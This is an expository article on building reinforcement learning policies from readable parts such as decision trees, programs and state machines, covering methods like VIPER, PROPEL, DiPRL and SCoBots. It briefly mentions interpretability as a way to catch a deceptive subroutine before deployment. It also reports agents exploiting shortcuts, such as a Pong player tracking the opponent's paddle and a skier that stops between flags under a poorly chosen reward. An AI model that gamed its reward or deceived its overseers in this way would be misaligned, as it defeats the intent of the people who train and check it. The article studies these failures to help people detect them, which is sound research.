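# Composing interpretable components to solve complex reinforcement learning tasks

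## The question and the concepts it rests on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts in an environment, collects rewards, and learns to adjust its behaviour to collect more. The rule it learns for choosing an action based on what it observes is called its policy. Today the policy is usually a neural network, which consists of a great many numbers that nobody can read as a set of instructions. Some researchers produce policies that people can read, in the form of short programs or small decision trees, but these tend to work only on simple tasks.

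A large program is also too big for anyone to understand all at once, so programmers build it from subroutines, which are small enough to understand one at a time and can be reused without rereading. The question is whether the same approach works for learned behaviour. Can small, readable policies, stacked in layers, do a hard task while a person still understands both the individual policies and how they fit together?

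### A key, a door and two rooms

In *Hierarchical Programmatic Reinforcement Learning via Learning to Compose Programs*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2023) use a benchmark task called DoorKey. An agent starts in a room with a key. Picking up the key unlocks the door to the next room, where the agent has to put the key on a target square. The world is an 8 × 8 grid with a left chamber of 6 × 3 squares and a right chamber of 6 × 2. The positions of the agent, the key and the target change at random between attempts. The agent earns a reward of 0.5 for picking up the key and another 0.5 for placing it on the target.

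A neural network for this task takes in the grid as an array of zeros and ones and puts out one of five actions: move, turn left, turn right, pick up, put down. Thousands of multiplications lie in between, and no single weight stands for the door. Here is the other way to write a policy:

```
def run():
    if not carrying_key():
        fetch_key()
    open_door()
    put_key_down_in_next_room()
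```

Anyone can understand the strategy from these five lines, but all the difficult parts are in the three subroutines. Each subroutine might contain another five readable lines or a neural network as opaque as the one it replaced.

The task is hard for program-writing methods. Liu and colleagues tested five methods that search for programs, or string them together, in the language of Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid. All five averaged 0.50 on DoorKey, with no variation across five random seeds. That is the score for picking up the key but never delivering it. The best of the five had scored a perfect 1.00 on all six tasks of an older Karel benchmark. The language is also more limited than ordinary programming languages. It has loops, conditions and a few sensors such as "front is clear", but its grammar allows only one definition per program and no calls to named subroutines.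 Writing the five lines above in it would require pasting in the full text of each part.

### States, returns and policies

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s, a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A state in the key-and-door task must therefore record whether the agent has the key, since the agent needs to make different moves from the same square before and after picking it up.

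The agent's aim is to maximise its expected return, the sum of its rewards over an episode with later rewards counting for less:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, typically a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that picks up the key at step 10 and delivers it at step 30 gets $0.5 \times 0.99^{10} + 0.5 \times 0.99^{30}$, or about 0.82. Taking longer would reduce this total, and failing to deliver the key would reduce it much more.

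A policy maps what the agent observes, and sometimes its memory, to an action. In a neural policy, a network computes that mapping. A program is also a policy, because running it in the environment yields an action at every step, and Liu and colleagues treat the search for a good program as a special case of the usual problem of maximising expected return. Unlike a plain table of states and actions, a program also keeps track of the line it has reached, which is a form of memory. When the program reaches `open_door()`, it relies on the agent already having the key. This keeps the code short, but the rest of the program will not detect if the agent has lost the key.

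"Interpretable policy" is a much looser term than any of these. According to Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, researchers apply it to trees, programs, first-order logic and linear maps. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a program as a "symbolic, executable, and understandable" representation of a policy, made up of control flow and interpretable primitives. This definition is convenient for sorting papers, but it assumes that programs are understandable, so it can't help determine whether a given program is. It seems better to treat interpretability as the degree to which a person can read the policy and work out what it will do.

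The size of a policy therefore matters as much as its form. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) argue that decision trees trained to imitate neural networks are explicit but often still too large to follow. They copied neural policies into trees of up to 1,024 leaves, the end points where a tree names an action. For balancing a pole on a cart, they could prune the tree to six leaves without losing performance. On a simulated running cheetah, the full-sized tree scored 5,023 against the network's 8,898, and on a two-legged walker it scored 1,815 against 3,917. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the cap on leaves caused these gaps. If they are right, a single tree would have to be even larger to match the network, and the full-sized tree is already too large for a person to read.

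### Simulatability and decomposability

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes two things people mean when they call a model transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the output. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. For example, a tree node might be labeled "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150".

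Lipton distinguished two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of a model and the other on the work needed to run it, because a large model can take little work to run. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves contains 1,023 tests, but any one decision passes through only ten of them. A reader can therefore check a single decision by hand without understanding what the tree does in general. Lipton concluded that no class of model is interpretable by nature, and that a deep enough tree or a long enough list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) gives the same warning about very large collections of simple rules.

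*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats every simulatable model as decomposable, but a decomposable model as simulatable only if it is self-contained enough for a person to reason about as a whole. Composition can produce a policy that is decomposable but not simulatable. Suppose every procedure has five lines and calls three others, five levels deep, with nothing shared between them. That makes 121 procedures and 605 lines. Each procedure is as easy to read as the first, so the policy is still decomposable, but few people could keep the whole in mind. Now suppose that each level below the top has just three procedures, which everything above them shares. The text shrinks to 13 procedures and 65 lines, but running it still takes 81 calls at the bottom level, so the policy is no shorter to trace.

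Lipton was writing about classifiers and other predictive models, and explicitly excluded reinforcement learning. Unlike a classifier's output, a policy's action affects the policy's next input, so a reader who wants to know where the agent will be in twenty steps has to simulate the environment as well as the program. Even a policy with a handful of rules can therefore be hard to predict.

### What a subroutine gives a programmer

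Programmers live with systems that nobody can simulate in full. What they rely on instead is abstraction, and it has a few distinct ingredients.

One of these concepts is the procedure as a black box, a name that stands for a result and hides how the code computes it. The section on black boxes in the SICP Comparison Edition, an online version of the textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, gives two ways to square a number. The first multiplies the number by itself; the second takes its logarithm, doubles it and exponentiates. A caller who looks only at the returned value should not be able to tell them apart. The textbook also says that cutting a program into its first ten lines, the next ten and so on would not produce useful parts, because each part has to accomplish an identifiable task.

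A component can be used safely by name only if it guarantees what it will do. The lecture slides for MIT's *6.001 Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs* (2004) call this guarantee the procedure's contract: given inputs of the right type, it will produce an output of a specified type. A fuller contract states what a component requires at the start (the precondition) and what it ensures at the end (the postcondition). The documentation of Eiffel, a programming language with contracts built in, gives the example of an airline ticket. The passenger must reach Santa Barbara airport at least five minutes before departure, with acceptable baggage and a paid fare, and in return gets to Chicago. Bertrand Meyer, who designed Eiffel, argued in Artima's *Design by Contract* that good components are not enough for a large system, because an explicit contract for every interaction between two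 components matters most.

Contracts make it possible to reuse code without rereading it, and some tools literally work this way. One is Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, which is a program that checks proofs about code. In an example from Técnico Lisboa's *Software Specification*, a procedure `Triple` calls `Double` and adds the original number. When the verifier checks `Triple`, it ignores the body of `Double` and uses only its postcondition, the guarantee that its result equals $2x$. That is enough to prove that `Triple` returns $2x + x = 3x$. Dafny's guide requires a postcondition to hold for every invocation and at every point where the procedure can return.

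Now look inside one of the subroutines from the two-room task. A first attempt might read:

```
def fetch_key():
    while not key_here():
        if front_is_clear():
            move()
        else:
            turn_left()
    pick_up()
```

This policy is short and every line has an obvious meaning, but it does not work. The agent walks to the wall ahead, turns left, and then keeps circling the room along the walls. In a room three squares wide and six long, it will miss a key on any of the four middle squares that touch no wall, unless its first walk happens to cross that square. The name implies that the agent can get a key from anywhere in the room, but the body lets it do so only from some squares. A reader who trusts the name will wrongly conclude that the five-line policy solves the task.

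A second, less obvious worry about those five lines is how they divide the task. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two designs for a small indexing program. One made each processing step a module, as a flowchart would. In the other, each module hid a design decision from the rest, such as how the program stores lines of text. Both designs worked, and the running code could be identical after assembly. But changing the storage format meant changing every module in the first design and only one in the second. In Parnas's judgement, the first system would "only be comprehensible as a whole". He advised against dividing a system by the order in which things happen, which is how fetch, open and put down divide this task. All three subroutines require finding a route through the rooms. A part called `go_to(place)`, which hides the map and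 the route-finding from the other parts, might be a better part than any of them.

A learned policy would have to meet four conditions to offer what a subroutine offers. First, a component's name would have to describe what it does, including in cases nobody has observed. Second, its contract would have to hold in the situations where other components call it. Learned components usually come with a success rate measured on a sample of situations, which is much weaker than Dafny's "every invocation". Third, other components would have to work without depending on its hidden details. This is harder for agents than for arithmetic, because squaring only returns a number, whereas `fetch_key` also changes where the agent is. Two versions that both get the key may finish on different squares, and the next component may perform badly from one of them. Fourth, the text that a person reads would have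 to be the policy that runs, or close enough to it that the difference does not matter.

### Filan's proposal and the spaghetti objection

One argument for wanting such policies comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. In July 2018 Daniel Filan proposed a line of research called mechanistic transparency, which he later said had probably been influenced by conversations with the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. It aimed to build tools that turn a trained neural network into pseudocode, an informal program for human readers, describing the algorithm the network implements. The pseudocode could use high-level primitives like "sort" or "detect cats". Each of these would reduce to further pseudocode, and so on down to pieces of the network small enough for a person to understand with pen and paper within an hour. Filan's high-level primitives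 are therefore components that can be broken down further, and only the pieces at the bottom are primitives in the strict sense.

He required that substituting the pseudocode for every primitive, level by level, give back the original network or something practically equivalent. He also required the network to be divided in a meaningful way, since describing a 256-layer image classifier as its first 128 layers followed by its last 128 would be accurate but useless. Ideally, a primitive would be clear enough to use elsewhere for the same function. Developers would then have a way to find bad behaviour, such as a subroutine for deceiving people, before deploying the system in situations they could not test.

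Filan thought this might work for systems that act. He found it hard to describe how he recognises a laptop by sight, but much easier to describe how he plays Tetris or even Go if he could use visual primitives such as "there's a laptop there". On this view, the decisions of a reinforcement learning policy are easier to explain, and most of the difficulty is in explaining its perception.

Work on similar ideas is now called mechanistic interpretability. Neel Nanda, whom Filan interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2023), compared it to recovering source code from a compiled program. Composing a policy from readable parts works in the opposite direction, because it starts with the source code.

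Wei Dai, who wrote the cryptography library Crypto++, had strong doubts about Filan's idea. He had once rewritten someone else's compression code from scratch because he could not find a bug in it, and his version was easier to understand but significantly slower. He argued that understandability takes a lot of resources to evaluate, and therefore to train for, and that it reduces performance. He thought a human-level system trained only for capability would become "spaghetti code written by a superintelligence", with too many modules and interactions for any team to follow. Training for both capability and understandability would be much harder, maybe impossible. But if developers built a system out of separately trained modules, Dai thought they could perhaps apply Filan's idea to some of the smaller ones that matter most for safety.

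On the first point, Filan hoped that some fairly simple quantity would make a system understandable if training rewarded it. He was wary of separate modules. Developers might train many small modules that each do something concrete, and then not know how to combine them into a generally capable system, or have to combine a huge number and trust that errors do not cascade. Or they might train a few large modules for big, complicated tasks, and those would themselves be hard to interpret.

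Failures can compound when components run in sequence. If each component succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, a chain of three succeeds about 86% of the time and a chain of ten about 60%. Real chains can do better if later components recover from earlier mistakes, or worse if one component normally stops in a situation the next has never encountered.

In a later exchange about the same programme, one critic estimated that training an image classifier cost about $50, while the effort already spent on understanding one came to roughly ten person-years, or $2.5 million, which is 50,000 times as much. He expected later efforts to be cheaper. He also expected every layer of abstraction to leak, meaning that a tidy description of a module would leave out the detail that causes trouble. Filan suggested retraining each module until it matched its description more closely. He hoped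 that if developers did this separately for each module, the remaining errors would be uncorrelated and would make performance somewhat worse without causing catastrophic failure. The critic replied that developers could also run the description itself in place of the module, if it was fast enough. He guessed that this would not work very well, because there are probably no good abstractions that do not leak.

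Neither side could cite experiments with composed policies. Filan told Dai that the first of his two branches, many small modules doing concrete tasks, would give him what he wanted from the approach, and that he hoped some people were working on it.

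## Single components: trees, programs and state machines as policies

The small modules that Filan hoped somebody was building already existed in 2018, though each worked alone. Researchers were training policies as decision trees and short programs, and state machines soon followed. These forms overlap, since any decision tree is also a program of nested if-statements. They are also all hard to train. Researchers train a neural network by adjusting all its parameters in the direction that raises the reward. This does not work on a tree, because a small change to a threshold usually leaves every action the same, and occasionally flips one completely. Most methods therefore train a network first and then look for a readable policy that copies it, which is called distillation.

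### Decision trees copied from a network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a method for distilling a network into a decision tree. It works in rounds:

1. Train a neural network on the task. This network, the "oracle", has to supply a value $Q(s,a)$ as well as an action. The value is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the network afterwards.
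2. Run a policy in the environment and record the states it reaches. In the first round this policy is the network, and in every later round it is the latest tree.
3. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add these examples to the ones from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from this pool, picking a state more often if a wrong action there would cost more.
5. Fit a new tree to the training set with CART, a standard algorithm that grows a tree one test at a time.
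6. After the last round, keep the tree that performs best.

The method runs the tree as well as the network because a tree makes small mistakes, and these carry the agent into states that the network never visits. Examples from the network alone would give no guidance there. An older imitation method called DAgger already did this. VIPER adds the weighting, which gives each state the weight

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a)$$

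where $V(s)$ is the return from letting the network choose. If the network would earn 10 from some state and the worst action would still earn 9.5, the weight is 0.5. If the worst action would lose everything, the weight is 10, and the state turns up in the training set twenty times as often.

Bastani and colleagues give an example of why counting mistakes is not enough. An agent starts in the middle of a long corridor. The oracle walks to the left end and then takes one step down to the largest reward. The student can only learn "always left" or "always right". "Always left" matches the oracle until the final turn but gets no reward. "Always right" disagrees with the oracle much more often but reaches a reward at the other end that is almost as large. Counting disagreements would therefore select "always left", while adding up the value lost at each step would select "always right". VIPER's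 weights only roughly approximate that sum, because they use the worst action in each state instead of the one the tree would take.

The weighting makes the trees much smaller. Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on Atari Pong, giving the tree the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle instead of the screen's pixels. VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, and DAgger needed 7,967. Balancing a pole on a cart took three nodes, one for a test and two for actions. For a running cheetah, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. That fits Ringer and Tokic's suspicion that their cap of 1,024 leaves limited their cheetah's performance.

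A tree with 769 nodes is hard for a person to read, but Bastani and colleagues wanted a policy that a computer could verify. What they could verify varied a lot between tasks. For Atari Pong, they had no equations for how the game moves, so they could not prove anything about winning. Instead, they took five random states and calculated how far the inputs could shift without changing the tree's action, which took under three seconds per state. Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of those states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

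Bastani and colleagues could prove more about a toy version of Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. A 31-node tree played it perfectly in tests, but Z3, a program that checks logical formulas, found a case near the edge of the screen where the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. The original network did not fail in this case, so distillation had introduced the fault. The researchers fixed it either by adding a test at the top of the tree or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, Z3 proved that the tree never loses, provided the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and has some minimum vertical speed.

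The proof for the pole and cart was much narrower. It covered ten time steps, from starting positions very close to upright, and used a linear approximation of the physics. When Bastani and colleagues checked for stability, meaning that the pole settles upright and stays there, both the tree and the network it was distilled from failed despite their perfect scores. They had to distil another tree from a classical controller before they could prove stability in a small region around the upright position.

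### Programs that switch between controllers

A tree whose leaves name fixed actions is better suited to a game with three buttons than to driving. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for programs that steer and accelerate a car in the racing simulator TORCS. The programs are built from PID controllers, which engineers have long used to hold a quantity near a target. A PID controller adds three terms, based on the current error, the sum of recent errors and how fast the reading is changing. Verma and colleagues wrote a small domain-specific language (DSL) for policies and restricted it with a grammar they call a sketch. The sketch allows any number of PID controllers, with if-statements to switch between them, but leaves the conditions and all the numbers unspecified.

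Their method, NDPS, fills these in. It starts with a trained network and a record of one lap the network drove, and builds a pool of programs that imitate the network on that lap. The program that gets the most reward becomes the starting point. NDPS then lists program shapes similar to the current one, shorter shapes first, and fits the numbers in each with Bayesian optimisation, a method for tuning a few parameters when each trial takes a lot of computation. It keeps the program whose outputs are closest to the network's. This program drives a lap, NDPS adds the actions the network would take in the situations on that lap to the record, and the search repeats until the reward stops improving.

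Here is an acceleration policy that NDPS found, rewritten in plainer notation:

```
if -0.001 < track_position < 0.001:
    accelerate(PID(rpm, target=0.44))
else:
    accelerate(PID(rpm, target=0.40))
```

Both controllers weight their three terms by 3.97, 0.01 and 48.79. The program uses two of the car's 29 sensors. If the engine speed is steady at 0.40, the error is 0.04 and the output is about 0.16 when the car is in the middle of the track, and both are zero when it is off-centre. A person can run this policy by hand and easily see that its strategy is to rev higher in the middle of the track. There is no comparable explanation of why the last weight is 48.79 rather than 40.

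The program was slower than the network, lapping the easier of two tracks in 61.6 seconds against 54.3 and the harder one in 159 seconds against 110, but it could finish laps on new tracks where the network crashed. When Verma and colleagues removed either the sketch or the situations from the program's own laps, NDPS produced nothing in twelve hours that could finish the race on either track. Removing the if-statements slowed the program by only 0.04 seconds on the easier track and about six seconds on the harder one. So most of the driving skill was in the PID controller, a component that people had designed decades earlier.

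### When the student cannot copy the teacher

Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "distillation gap" for the performance lost when a program imitates a network. One cause is that a short program cannot express everything a network does. The corridor example illustrates another. When no available program can carry out the teacher's strategy, the closest imitation may perform worse than a quite different program that is available, and better imitation does not help.

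Their method, PROPEL, keeps changing the teacher. It begins with a program $\pi$ and adds a small neural correction $f$:

$$h(s) = \pi(s) + \lambda f(s)$$

PROPEL first holds the program fixed and trains only the correction, using ordinary gradient methods to improve the return. It then searches for a new program that imitates the sum $h$, using a method like NDPS or VIPER. This second step is a projection, because it takes a policy from the large space of programs plus networks back to the nearest program. PROPEL then discards the correction and repeats both steps from the new program. Since $\lambda$ is small, each teacher $h$ is a modest improvement on the current student and behaves much like it. Used alone, NDPS or VIPER amounts to a single projection from a fixed teacher.

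Verma and colleagues prove that the errors from imperfect imitation do not build up over the rounds. The proof assumes that cost is a convex function of the policy, which roughly means that it has no local minima worse than the global one. There is little reason to expect this of a racing simulator, so their experiments are better evidence. The table gives median lap times in seconds over 25 runs, with "crashed" where more than half the runs failed to finish a lap.

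| Policy | G-Track | Aalborg | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | 312.92 | 244.19 | 402.89 |
| Neural network | 78.82 | 101.06 | crashed |
| NDPS program | 108.25 | 163.25 | crashed |
| PROPEL program | 93.67 | 147.28 | 256.59 |
| VIPER tree | 83.60 | 110.57 | crashed |
| PROPEL tree | 78.33 | 109.83 | 236.01 |

PROPEL did better than one-off distillation on every track, partly because it started from a working policy that a person had written. In these runs that policy was the slow, safe controller in the first row, while NDPS and VIPER copied networks that often crashed. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from those same networks, it failed on several tracks too.

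### State machines and the parking problem

None of these policies can easily repeat a manoeuvre. A car leaving a tight parking space, for example, may have to move forward, then back, then forward again. Halfway along the gap, its sensors give much the same readings in both directions, so a tree that uses only the current readings cannot determine which way the car should be going, and the policy needs some memory.

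Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, used state machines. A state machine is always in one of a few modes. Each mode has a simple rule for acting, and conditions on the sensor readings determine when it gives way to another mode. Theirs for parking comes to this:

```
mode 1: forward at 2.4, steer 0.35
    if gap_ahead <= 0.31:   go to mode 2
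    if x <= -1.13:          go to mode 3
mode 2: backward at 2.0, steer -0.09
    if gap_behind <= 0.33:  go to mode 1
mode 3: forward at 1.6, steer -0.35
    if heading <= 1.58:     stop
```

The car alternates between modes 1 and 2 as many times as the space requires, then straightens up in mode 3. Inala and colleagues also edited the machine by hand, raising the steering in mode 1 to its maximum of 0.5 and cutting both gap thresholds to 0.1, so that the car turned harder and used more of the space. Changing a network this way would require retraining it.

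Optimising such a machine directly got stuck in poor solutions that performed badly even on the training problems, so the method alternates between a teacher and a student instead. For each starting position, the teacher is a fixed sequence of actions with fixed durations, such as "forward-left for two seconds, back-right for one". A numerical optimiser can find good sequences because it has a model of the car's motion. The student is a state machine fitted to all the sequences at once. The fitting procedure repeats two steps. It estimates which mode each segment probably belongs to, then chooses the actions and switching conditions that best fit those assignments.

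Two equally good sequences may have nothing in common, and then no small machine can produce both. Inala and colleagues therefore score each sequence on both its reward and how likely the current student is to produce it. The next round of sequences has more in common, so the student can fit it better. This addresses the distillation gap by choosing, among good teachers, the ones that the student can copy. In one illustration with two starting positions, the teacher had the best possible reward of 0 from the beginning, while the student's scores improved from −0.30 and −0.36 after the first round to −0.15 and −0.04 after the second.

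Every machine they learned had at most four modes, and they say the method is not meant for large machines. Each ordered pair of distinct modes may or may not have a transition, so four modes allow $2^{12}$ (4,096) patterns of connection and eight modes allow $2^{56}$ (about 72 quadrillion). These counts don't include the choice of a condition for each transition.

A state machine is already a small composition, with modes as components and conditions that determine when to switch between them. The policy in *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies* (Wabartha and Pineau, 2024) has equally simple components, but a neural network chooses between them. The components are 8 or 64 linear formulas, each a weighted sum of physical readings such as joint angles. On a set of simulated robots, the 8- and 64-formula versions had overall scores of 0.81 and 0.85, against 0.87 for an ordinary network.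 The network that selects a formula at each step has three layers of 1,024 units. A reader can therefore see exactly how the robot turns readings into movement at any moment, but not why it is using that particular formula. The key-and-door program had the reverse problem, with a readable top level but possibly opaque subroutines.

### Learning programs directly

In *DiPRL*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) try to do without the neural teacher by making programs differentiable, training them with gradient descent, and gradually making them discrete. Their programs are chains of the form "if this, do A; otherwise, if that, do B", where each condition compares a weighted sum of readings with zero. During training, a condition gives a probability of taking its branch instead of a firm yes or no. The policy is an average over chains of different depths, each with its own probability $p_d$. It changes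 smoothly with its parameters, so gradient descent can improve it.

However, an average of several programs is not itself a readable program. An earlier method, π-PRL, trained the average and then extracted the most probable program. On a maze task for a simulated four-legged robot, extraction lowered the score from 363 to −506, and further training raised it only to −224. This is the same distillation gap within a single method, with the soft, averaged program as the teacher and the hard, extracted program as the student.

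DiPRL penalises the uncertainty about depth while training is still going on. It measures this uncertainty by the entropy

$$H = -\sum_d p_d \log p_d$$

which is zero when one depth has all the probability. At an entropy of 0.05, no more than 5% of the probability can lie on chains that the final program leaves out. DiPRL tunes the strength of the penalty automatically, so that training can try several depths early on and settle later. Settling too early is costly. When Hu and colleagues set the target entropy to zero, the score on their DoorKey task fell from 0.95 to 0.61. On the maze, DiPRL's final program scored 220, well above what π-PRL recovered, though still below π-PRL's soft version.

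The next table shows average scores over three runs on five simpler tasks. Higher is better, even when scores are negative. This version of DoorKey has different actions and scoring from the one the Karel methods failed on.

| Task | Neural network | VIPER | π-PRL | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −62.6 | −67.8 | −89.4 | −79.9 |
| MountainCar | −98.6 | −97.1 | −171.8 | −110.8 |
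| DoorKey | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| LunarLander | 283.1 | 164.3 | 257.2 | 260.2 |

VIPER, limited here to trees of depth six, did well on the classic control tasks but badly on DoorKey and LunarLander, even though the network it copied was good at both. DiPRL nearly matched the network on DoorKey. Distillation is still the better choice for Acrobot and MountainCar, so whether to learn programs directly depends on the task. Hu and colleagues also note that their language has no loops. If the best strategy needs one, DiPRL may produce a readable program that performs less well. They have not yet tested whether people understand the programs any better.

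A second paper by the same group, *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026), applies programs to a factory problem. In job shop scheduling, each job is a series of operations on particular machines, each machine can do one operation at a time, and the aim is to finish everything as early as possible. Factories often use simple rules for what to do next, such as taking the operation with the shortest processing time. The method, ProRL, learns a program that switches between five of these rules. It makes random changes to the program's structure, fits the numbers in each variant with Bayesian optimisation and keeps the best one. This is one of the programs it found:

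```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0:
    most_work_remaining()
elif -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0:
    least_operations_remaining()
else:
    shortest_processing_time()
```

The abbreviations stand for five summaries of the factory's state. AM, for instance, is the share of machines that are free. A factory manager would know all three rules by name, but the first condition is much harder to put into words because it depends on five quantities at once.

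On standard problems with 15 jobs and 15 machines, ProRL's schedules took 9.1% longer than the best known ones, compared with 17.0% for a neural network choosing between the same rules. CP-SAT, a conventional solver given an hour per problem, almost matched the best known schedules. With 100 jobs and 20 machines, ProRL did best, at 1.0% over the best known schedules, compared with 3.9% for CP-SAT and 7.1% for the network. ProRL trains afresh for every problem, so these figures show how well a short program can schedule the problem it was trained on, not whether it would work on new ones.

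Hu and colleagues limited the programs to a depth of four because large programs are hard for people to understand. They suggest building nested programs by letting finished programs serve as actions inside new ones, alongside the five rules.

### Why one component is not enough

A single program could in principle grow until it handled any task, but expressiveness is the first obstacle. Hu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the error of the best possible scheduling program shrinks exponentially with its depth. However, each extra level can double the number of branches. With five inputs, halving every region of the input space along each one takes five levels, which multiplies the number of branches by 32. The cheetah tree, for example, used 9,757 nodes to get close to one network.

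The computation needed for search grows even faster. With seven readings and three actions, and ignoring thresholds, Pong has 63 possible decision trees with one test, about 515 million with five and roughly $8 \times 10^{17}$ with ten. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies*, similarly warn that even moderately sophisticated policies can require an "untenably large" search. Distillation avoids most of this search because a teacher's labelled examples let CART choose one test at a time. But CART can then build a tree with hundreds of tests, which is again hard to read. Even four full levels of ProRL's conditions would contain 15 tests and 90 weights.

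Dividing the task would help with all of these problems. If two trees of five tests could do the work of one tree of ten, searching for each separately would cover about a billion candidates instead of $8 \times 10^{17}$. But this reduction requires each tree to have its own measure of success, so that a search can judge one without trying every version of the other. A person or an algorithm also has to decide where to divide the task.

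Research on dividing tasks in this way is called hierarchical reinforcement learning. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) warn that an unsuitable division can slow learning or rule out the best policy. In their example, an agent with a ready-made skill for opening doors doesn't have to relearn the motor control, but the skill may fail on a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle.

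## What the components can see: symbols, sensors and concepts

Dividing a task gives each component a smaller job, but every component still needs information about its surroundings. The rule "if the front is clear, move" is easy to read because the work of checking whether the front is clear is done elsewhere. In Karel, the simulator checks its map. A robot with a camera would need a vision system, which today is usually a neural network. Its one-line rule would then depend on many weights that nobody can interpret.

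The symbol grounding problem is the difficulty of tying a symbol like `front_is_clear` to the situations it is supposed to describe. Some researchers write functions by hand to deal with it, such as one that subtracts the height of a paddle from the height of a ball. Such a function is easy to check, but it needs the two heights as inputs. In a simulator, researchers can read these from the program's internal state, which is almost always right. Outside a simulator there is no such state, so they have to train a model to produce the symbols from pixels. This model makes mistakes, and its workings are usually opaque.

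### Objects, relations and actions

A concept bottleneck is a layer of named quantities that all information must pass through between the input and the decision. A bird classifier with a bottleneck might first estimate features such as wing colour and then use only those estimates to name the species. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, put two such layers in a row for agents that play Atari games. They call the agents SCoBots, for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. A decision has three steps:

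$$s_t \xrightarrow{\omega} \Omega_t \xrightarrow{\mu} \Gamma_t \xrightarrow{\rho} a_t$$

1. The object extractor $\omega$ turns the latest frames $s_t$ into a list of objects $\Omega_t$. Each has a class, such as "ball", along with its current and previous positions, size, colour and orientation.
2. The relation extractor $\mu$ applies hand-written functions to these objects. The results $\Gamma_t$ include the distance between two objects along each axis, an object's speed, and the point where its path will cross another object.
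3. The action selector $\rho$ chooses the action $a_t$. Delfosse and colleagues first train a small neural network for this step, then use VIPER to distil it into a decision tree.

In one state of a skiing game, for example, the tree steers right because the horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. Relations like this distance help trees more than networks. Without them, the trees did worse on six of nine games, while networks given the same objects did noticeably worse on only one. A tree that tests one number at a time needs many tests to approximate the difference between two positions, which a network can compute directly.

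In these experiments, Delfosse and colleagues extracted objects with OCAtari, a tool that reads them from the game's working memory rather than from the screen. In the table, "guided" means that a person removed concepts that seemed irrelevant and, in some games, added extra rewards.

| Game | Network reading the screen | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 8,503 |
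| Bowling | 102.2 | 106.6 | 137.4 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −8.3 |

SCoBots roughly matched or beat the networks, but the networks were not very strong. On an older version of the games, which does not randomly repeat the player's last action, the same kind of network scored 13,297 on Kangaroo and 10,433 on Asterix. The improvement in Skiing came from an extra reward for approaching the flags and moving fast, which the network did not get. Named concepts made that reward easy to write, but choosing what to reward was still hard. When Delfosse and colleagues rewarded only the skier's position relative to the flags, the agent learned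 to stop between them.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, the unguided tree compared its own paddle's height with the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball. Delfosse and colleagues measured a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

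To test this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The scores of both the SCoBots and the screen-reading networks fell to about the level of random play. The networks had apparently learned a similar shortcut, but importance maps, the usual way of inspecting them, had not revealed it. These maps highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's decision, and they had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a good player. Once the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects, SCoBots learned to play well whether or not it was visible.

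This is good evidence that named inputs can help people find faults, since the problem was visible in a single comparison in the tree and one deletion fixed it. However, a reader could trust the label "height of the opponent's paddle" only because the number came straight from the game's memory.

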